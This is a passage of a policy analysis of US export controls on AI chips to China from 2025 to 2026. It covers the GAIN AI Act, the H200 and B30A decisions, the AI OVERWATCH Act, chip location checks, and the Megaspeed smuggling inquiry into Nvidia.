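Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a late-September summary by the law firm Akin. They kept it, and on 9 October the Senate passed the NDAA, including the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* quotes Carson calling it "a major win for U.S. economic competitiveness and national security".

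The margin is weak evidence of support for the chip provision, because senators were voting on the whole defence bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the provision was part of a package of noncontroversial amendments. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Senate's version also required that foreign buyers not use the chips to compete with American firms outside the buyers' own domestic market. In the House, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a similar measure but could not get a floor vote, which left the decision to negotiators from the two chambers.

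At the end of October, President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, for trade talks that included chip sales. That week Carson, Cass and a group of former security officials wrote to congressional leaders asking them to keep the Act in the final bill. In MacKenzie's release about the letter, Carson said the solution was easy: "sell the chips to U.S. labs first."

### The B30A

By then the debate had moved from the H20 to Blackwell. Trump had said in August that he might allow a weakened Blackwell, and Nvidia was developing one for China, the B30A. ARI wrote a memo opposing Blackwell sales to China.

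The Institute for Progress published the most detailed figures in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), days before the Trump–Xi meeting. According to press reports, the B30A would have one processor die and four memory stacks, half as many of each as the B300, and would cost about half as much. A Chinese lab could make up the difference by buying twice as many. The think tank estimated that a B30A cluster would cost around 20% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, mainly because it would need more networking. The B30A would have more than 12 times the H20's processing power.

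To estimate how sales would affect the American lead, the think tank assumed that in 2026 US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the US production that did not go to China. The table shows the think tank's ratios, along with quantities derived from its assumptions.

| Scenario for 2026 | US compute (million B300s) | Chinese compute (million B300s) | US lead |
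|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban, no smuggling | 5.17 | 0.17 | 31 times |
| Export ban, 4% of chips smuggled | 5.17 | 0.44 | 11.7 times |
| B30A sales equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output, factories can expand | 5.17 | 1.30 | 4.0 times |
| The same sales, factories cannot expand | 4.32 | 1.30 | 3.3 times |

The think tank's summary compares the first and third rows, where the lead falls from 31 times to less than four. But a ban with no smuggling is unrealistic. Against the 4% baseline, which reflects an estimate of smuggling in 2024, the lead falls from about 12 times to four, which is still a big change. The more aggressive scenarios, with larger sales, reduce the lead further.

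These figures also show a limit of the GAIN AI Act. If factories could not expand, American buyers would lose about 16% of their chips, and the bill was designed to prevent that loss. But most of the fall in the lead would happen even if American buyers lost nothing, because China would get so many more chips. A rule that allows exports once American buyers have been served would do little to prevent that. ARI needed the separate security argument to oppose B30A exports when chips were not scarce.

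### Trump approves the H200

Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* lists Microsoft, a major buyer of chips, among the bill's supporters, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its opponents. In December, congressional negotiators left the bill out of the final NDAA.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the government would take 25% of the sales, up from the 15% it had asked for on the H20. AMD and Intel would get approval for similar chips. The H200 is from the Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell, and matches the H100 in arithmetic performance, so its score is about 15,800. That is more than three times the level at which BIS should refuse a licence under the GAIN amendment. If the bill had been law, Nvidia would also have had to certify that it had no American backlog for the H200, which Huang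 had described in August as sold out.

Carson told Reuters that the decision "puts our competitive edge up for sale". He predicted that the world would regret it when China began supplying its military with AI built on American chips. As with the H20, the fee did not address the security objection. The government later collected the money as a tariff. Nvidia must pay it on the Taiwanese-made H200s before selling them in China, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026).

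James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military whose work had helped persuade the first Trump administration to sanction the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, expected the decision to have less effect. He told Reuters that Beijing did not want to depend on Nvidia in the long term, "so these gains will likely be transitory". He probably meant Nvidia's gains rather than China's, since his reasoning implies that Chinese customers would buy its chips only until they could do without them. On that reading, he doubted that the administration could keep China dependent, as it hoped to, and his remark offers little reassurance about what the Chinese army might do with the chips in the meantime.

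The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says that the core principles of the GAIN AI Act went into the rule on H200 exports that the administration published in January 2026. If so, ARI's idea of serving Americans first became part of a policy that allowed the sales Carson had condemned.

Chris McGuire, a former official who had signed the October letter, predicted in The Standard's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China Trump says* that China "would almost certainly accept" the H200 because it was better than anything Chinese companies could make. But on 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement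 included Hong Kong.

Deliveries then picked up a little. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Together, these chips have about a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's Horinger site. Stan puts H200 sales to China at less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July. In November, Nvidia still excluded China from its forecast for the following quarter, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026).

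Beijing was a large part of the reason. Washington had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but the Chinese government wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. That has so far prevented the flood of chips into China that Carson feared. Chinese companies can still use H200s in data centres abroad, so mainland deliveries may understate how much computing power they eventually gain from Trump's decision.

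## New export bills and the Nvidia smuggling inquiry, December 2025 to December 2026

Eleven days after Trump approved the H200 sales, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block them. ARI endorsed the bill the same day. It has also backed three narrower bills on smuggling and chipmaking equipment.

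### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The bill copies the procedure for arms sales. Since 1976 the executive branch has had to tell Congress about a major weapons sale before approving it, so that Congress has time to pass a resolution against it. Under the version of 21 January 2026, as Khawam describes it, the Commerce Department would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before it licensed the export of a powerful AI chip to China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Cuba.

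Commerce must refuse, without review, exports of any chip stronger than the H200. It must also refuse exports of any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that reaches the lower thresholds for review, which stops Nvidia from designing a new chip just under the ban, as it did with the H20.

| Chip | What the January 2026 version would require |
|---|---|
| H20 | Possibly notice to Congress, because of its fast memory |
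| H200 | Notice to Congress and a 30-day wait |
| B30A or B300 (Blackwell) | Refusal |
| A new chip with the H200's performance, first sold in 2027 | Refusal |

The review is the weaker part because a president can veto a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under this procedure, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam points out that Congress has more influence earlier, because the State Department informally tells committee leaders about a planned sale and generally waits if one of them objects. It is unclear whether Commerce would do the same for chips.

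Other provisions would have had a quicker effect. The January version cancels existing licences for the chips it covers and freezes new ones until 14 days after the administration gives Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China. That would have temporarily halted H200 sales even if Congress never voted on any of them.

Carson argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) that AI chips are "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports". He expected advanced militaries to depend on them. Comparing chips to weapons is imperfect, since the main Chinese buyers are companies such as ByteDance, but Congress has treated a commercial product like a weapon before. In the defence bill for 1999, it moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled arms because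 it feared that China was acquiring the technology.

Carson also praised the bill's provisions for faster exports to allies. The bill would exempt approved American cloud companies from some licensing when they install chips outside the listed countries, as long as they keep ownership and control. This partly answers the objection that strict licensing pushes partner countries toward other suppliers, which ARI did not address in January 2025.

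The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. David Sacks opposed it, replying "Correct" to a post that called it an assault on presidential authority. About a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks within two days, and Mast blamed Nvidia. Nvidia has not confirmed any connection, and it is not known whether anyone paid for the campaign, or who.

### Location checks, chipmaking tools and whistleblowers

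The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Rocco says in the ARI release *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that this would help detect smuggling to China and other restricted places.

One way to do this is to time the chip's reply to a message. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. The check also cannot show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting it in Singapore would pass. A chip still in its box cannot reply, though a long silence would give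 an inspector a reason to visit.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. Chris McGuire, the former official who signed ARI's October 2025 letter and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, says it would ban ASML from exporting any of its deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines to China (McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). These machines project circuit patterns onto silicon through a thin layer of water, which allows finer detail. ASML is Dutch, so the bill relies on pressing allies to restrict their own companies.

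This bill helps ARI answer a common objection to chip bans, which is that they push China to make its own chips. If Chinese factories cannot get the tools, China will find it harder to replace banned Nvidia chips with Huawei's. But ARI goes too far in saying that the act "would prevent" countries of concern from building up domestic production. Chinese factories would keep the machines they own, and Huawei's output is already growing.

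The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people anywhere in the world who report suspected chip smuggling to the Commerce Department. It is meant to draw tips from people such as warehouse staff or a smuggler's accountant, who may see things that a small enforcement agency never will.

In Rocco's *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*, Carson gave the same reason for this bill and the MATCH Act, that gaps in the controls were letting competitors acquire American technology "through both legal and illicit means". He made the same case for the Chip Security Act in July. His argument had broadened since the H20 letters, which were mostly about sales that Washington could refuse to license.

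In the same release, ARI supported a White House request to increase BIS's budget by $215 million and said public opinion strongly backed "this approach". The poll results it cited were about the use of AI in lethal force and government surveillance, not export enforcement.

### From committee to the defence bill

By mid-July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all four bills. On 14 July news broke that the manager's amendment to the Senate's NDAA, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of the bill, would include AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, but not the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. According to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, the new version of AI OVERWATCH cut the ban on Blackwell-class sales from two years to 18 months.

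Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate's version had only cleared the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

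Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last needed to put three export-control bills into the final text of the defense bill, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

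Congress had not passed the package by 5 December. McGuire thought it would probably pass by the end of the year, and said it included AI OVERWATCH and the MATCH Act. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act at about the same point in 2025, but this time the leaders have agreed to the bills.

The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because Washington already keeps those chips from China. It would mainly stop Trump from reversing that policy. If the 18-month ban began in December 2026, it would end around June 2028, about seven months before his term ends.

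### The smuggling letter of August 2025

Carson had asked Congress to investigate Nvidia well before Scott's committee took up the subject. On 7 August 2025 he wrote to Scott, Mast and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, to ask for a hearing on chip diversion, the movement of chips to buyers or countries barred from having them. The Financial Times had reported that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China that year despite the controls.

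MacKenzie, in *ARI to Congress*, lists the letter's three questions:

1. Did Nvidia know about the diversion and resale of its chips to China, or have any way of seeing it?
2. What was the company doing internally to track the black market?
3. What responsibility do American companies have to keep chips from restricted users?

Carson argued that Nvidia's claim to have found "no evidence" of diversion was hard to reconcile with the scale of the trade, the size of the equipment and the open sale of banned chips in China. He also cited a criminal case from the same week, in which prosecutors said two people had set up a shell company soon after the 2022 controls and used it to send chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. ARI said such transactions should have raised red flags that BIS tells exporters to look for.

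This is a good case for holding a hearing, but it doesn't show that Nvidia knew about the smuggling. A manufacturer can lose track of a product after two or three resales, and open advertisements in China don't show which customer supplied the chips. In his letter, Carson rightly put the point mostly as a question.

### Megaspeed

The later inquiry centres on Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, almost five times the value of the chips in the Financial Times investigation. Nobody has shown how much of Megaspeed's hardware, if any, went to China.

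McGuire's account of Megaspeed's early history draws partly on The New York Times. About three weeks after the October 2023 rule extended the controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, then one of its executives, to a newly formed Singaporean one. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won Alibaba as its main customer and raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Suppliers needed no licence to ship them because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean.

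In 2024, Commerce Department officials inspecting a site in Malaysia reportedly found Nvidia hardware still in boxes, which made them suspect it was really bound for China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suggests one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist. Existing rules did not stop Nvidia's customers from selling AI chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States.

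In November 2026 news organisations reported that US intelligence agencies suspected Alice Huang, who had by then left Megaspeed, of working for China's Ministry of State Security. Investigators reportedly believed that she had cultivated a personal relationship with Jensen Huang to learn about Nvidia. The relationship is not in dispute, but the intelligence link is a suspicion, and *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro 2026) calls it an alleged operation. Castro also reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it is cooperating with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to review its chip inventory. Singapore is also investigating.

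Nvidia's board opened an inquiry, and Huang resigned on 12 November. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him as president, chief executive and director. The board said it had consulted senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang later disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to put officials in touch with the board. The board's confidence therefore rests partly on advice from an administration that had publicly backed Huang. A committee of independent directors is continuing the investigation.

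### The rule of 16 November

While Huang was out of his job, the administration issued a rule tightening the controls without waiting for Congress. Companies now need a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips that they could not legally buy, and revives Biden-era restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

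Suppliers to a company like Megaspeed would now need a licence regardless of who was listed as its owner. Even if a Chinese affiliate bought the chips inside the United States, sending them on to Singapore would count as an export. The rental ban addresses a gap CSET's analysts noticed in 2023.

The new rule was written with a specific case in mind. It applies the reasoning behind the AI Diffusion Framework, which Carson had supported, to only five countries. It may be easier to evade than the framework, since a shell company can register in a country the rule doesn't cover.

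### What Huang told Congress

On 1 December, Huang spent more than 11 hours in closed-door meetings with members of the House Foreign Affairs and China committees. Some of them later accused him of "willful blindness" to security risks (Scripps News, *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks*, 2026). Two days later he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. These were the three committees Carson had written to almost 16 months earlier, but the Megaspeed reports are a much more likely reason for the questioning than ARI's request.

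Huang made a concession on Carson's first question, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to McGuire, Huang said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. The month he became aware matters because in May 2025 he was still saying publicly that there was no evidence of diversion.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them. This denial could be true even if the chips reached China, and it doesn't cover resale by other customers. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. If Nvidia did put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list, somebody at the company had doubts by June 2025, though it may have listed Megaspeed for another reason.

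Huang said more about the second question, but mostly about the future. Nvidia has a global team for export controls and has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. It has also created the posts of vice president of global intelligence and chief compliance officer, though it was only starting its search for a compliance officer on 23 November. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. None of this explains what checks Nvidia made when it certified Megaspeed in 2023.

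Nobody yet knows whether Nvidia broke the law. Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone and, by McGuire's account, that he could not be responsible for where his customers resold chips. McGuire calls the affair at least "a massive compliance failure" and says it shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private firms.

Senators also asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not find out. McGuire considers this the most important gap, since the number would show how much China had gained. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Pete Ricketts, whom Public First's allied super PAC had planned to support, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard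 Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

In the written testimony, Huang said that America should always have access to the most advanced chips first, and to more of them than any other country. That was closer to ARI's position than Nvidia's lobbying had been. Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have made first access a legal requirement.

### Would better enforcement be enough?

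Castro, who had defended the H20 sales in 2025, wrote on the day Huang resigned that Congress risked finishing China's work for it. Nvidia had lost its leader, and its shareholders had lost hundreds of billions of dollars. He argued that under broad new limits Nvidia would also lose foreign customers and leave more of the market to Chinese chipmakers, so he preferred targeted enforcement. He said AI OVERWATCH would expose even lawful sales to political uncertainty.

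Castro's own evidence weakens his point about Chinese chipmakers. He notes that Beijing told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips in November 2025 and discouraged purchases of the H200 two months later. Huawei therefore already has much of the protection that an American ban would give it. His point about cloud services is stronger. A provider that must keep out Chinese users has to find out who really owns each customer, and Megaspeed's change of ownership shows how hard that can be.

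O'Bagy, who directs federal policy at the technology industry group TechNet, urged Congress to be cautious about attaching export controls to the NDAA. She argues that BIS already has enough legal authority and needs money, technical staff and better intelligence to use it. She also says mandatory location tracking would raise costs and create privacy and security problems. ARI agrees with her about BIS's budget but disagrees that more enforcement would be enough without new law.

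BIS closed several gaps with the November rule without needing a new statute, which supports O'Bagy's argument about its authority. But officials had reportedly found the unopened boxes in Malaysia two years earlier, so a shortage of inspectors cannot be the whole explanation. The administration can also withdraw a rule as quickly as it issued one, as it did when it reversed the H20 ban after three months, and that is a good reason to put the Blackwell ban into law.

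It is a weaker argument for location tracking, where the dispute is about cost and whether the checks would work. Fleet Intelligence suggests that some monitoring is practical, but legally required monitoring would have to work even when owners try to defeat it.

The January version of AI OVERWATCH would probably not have affected Megaspeed, because it covered licences for China and a few other countries, and the chips went to a company that was officially Singaporean. Location checks might have detected any chips later switched on in China. A reward might have persuaded an employee to report the boxes or the change of ownership, but the Senate's July amendment left out the whistleblower bill.
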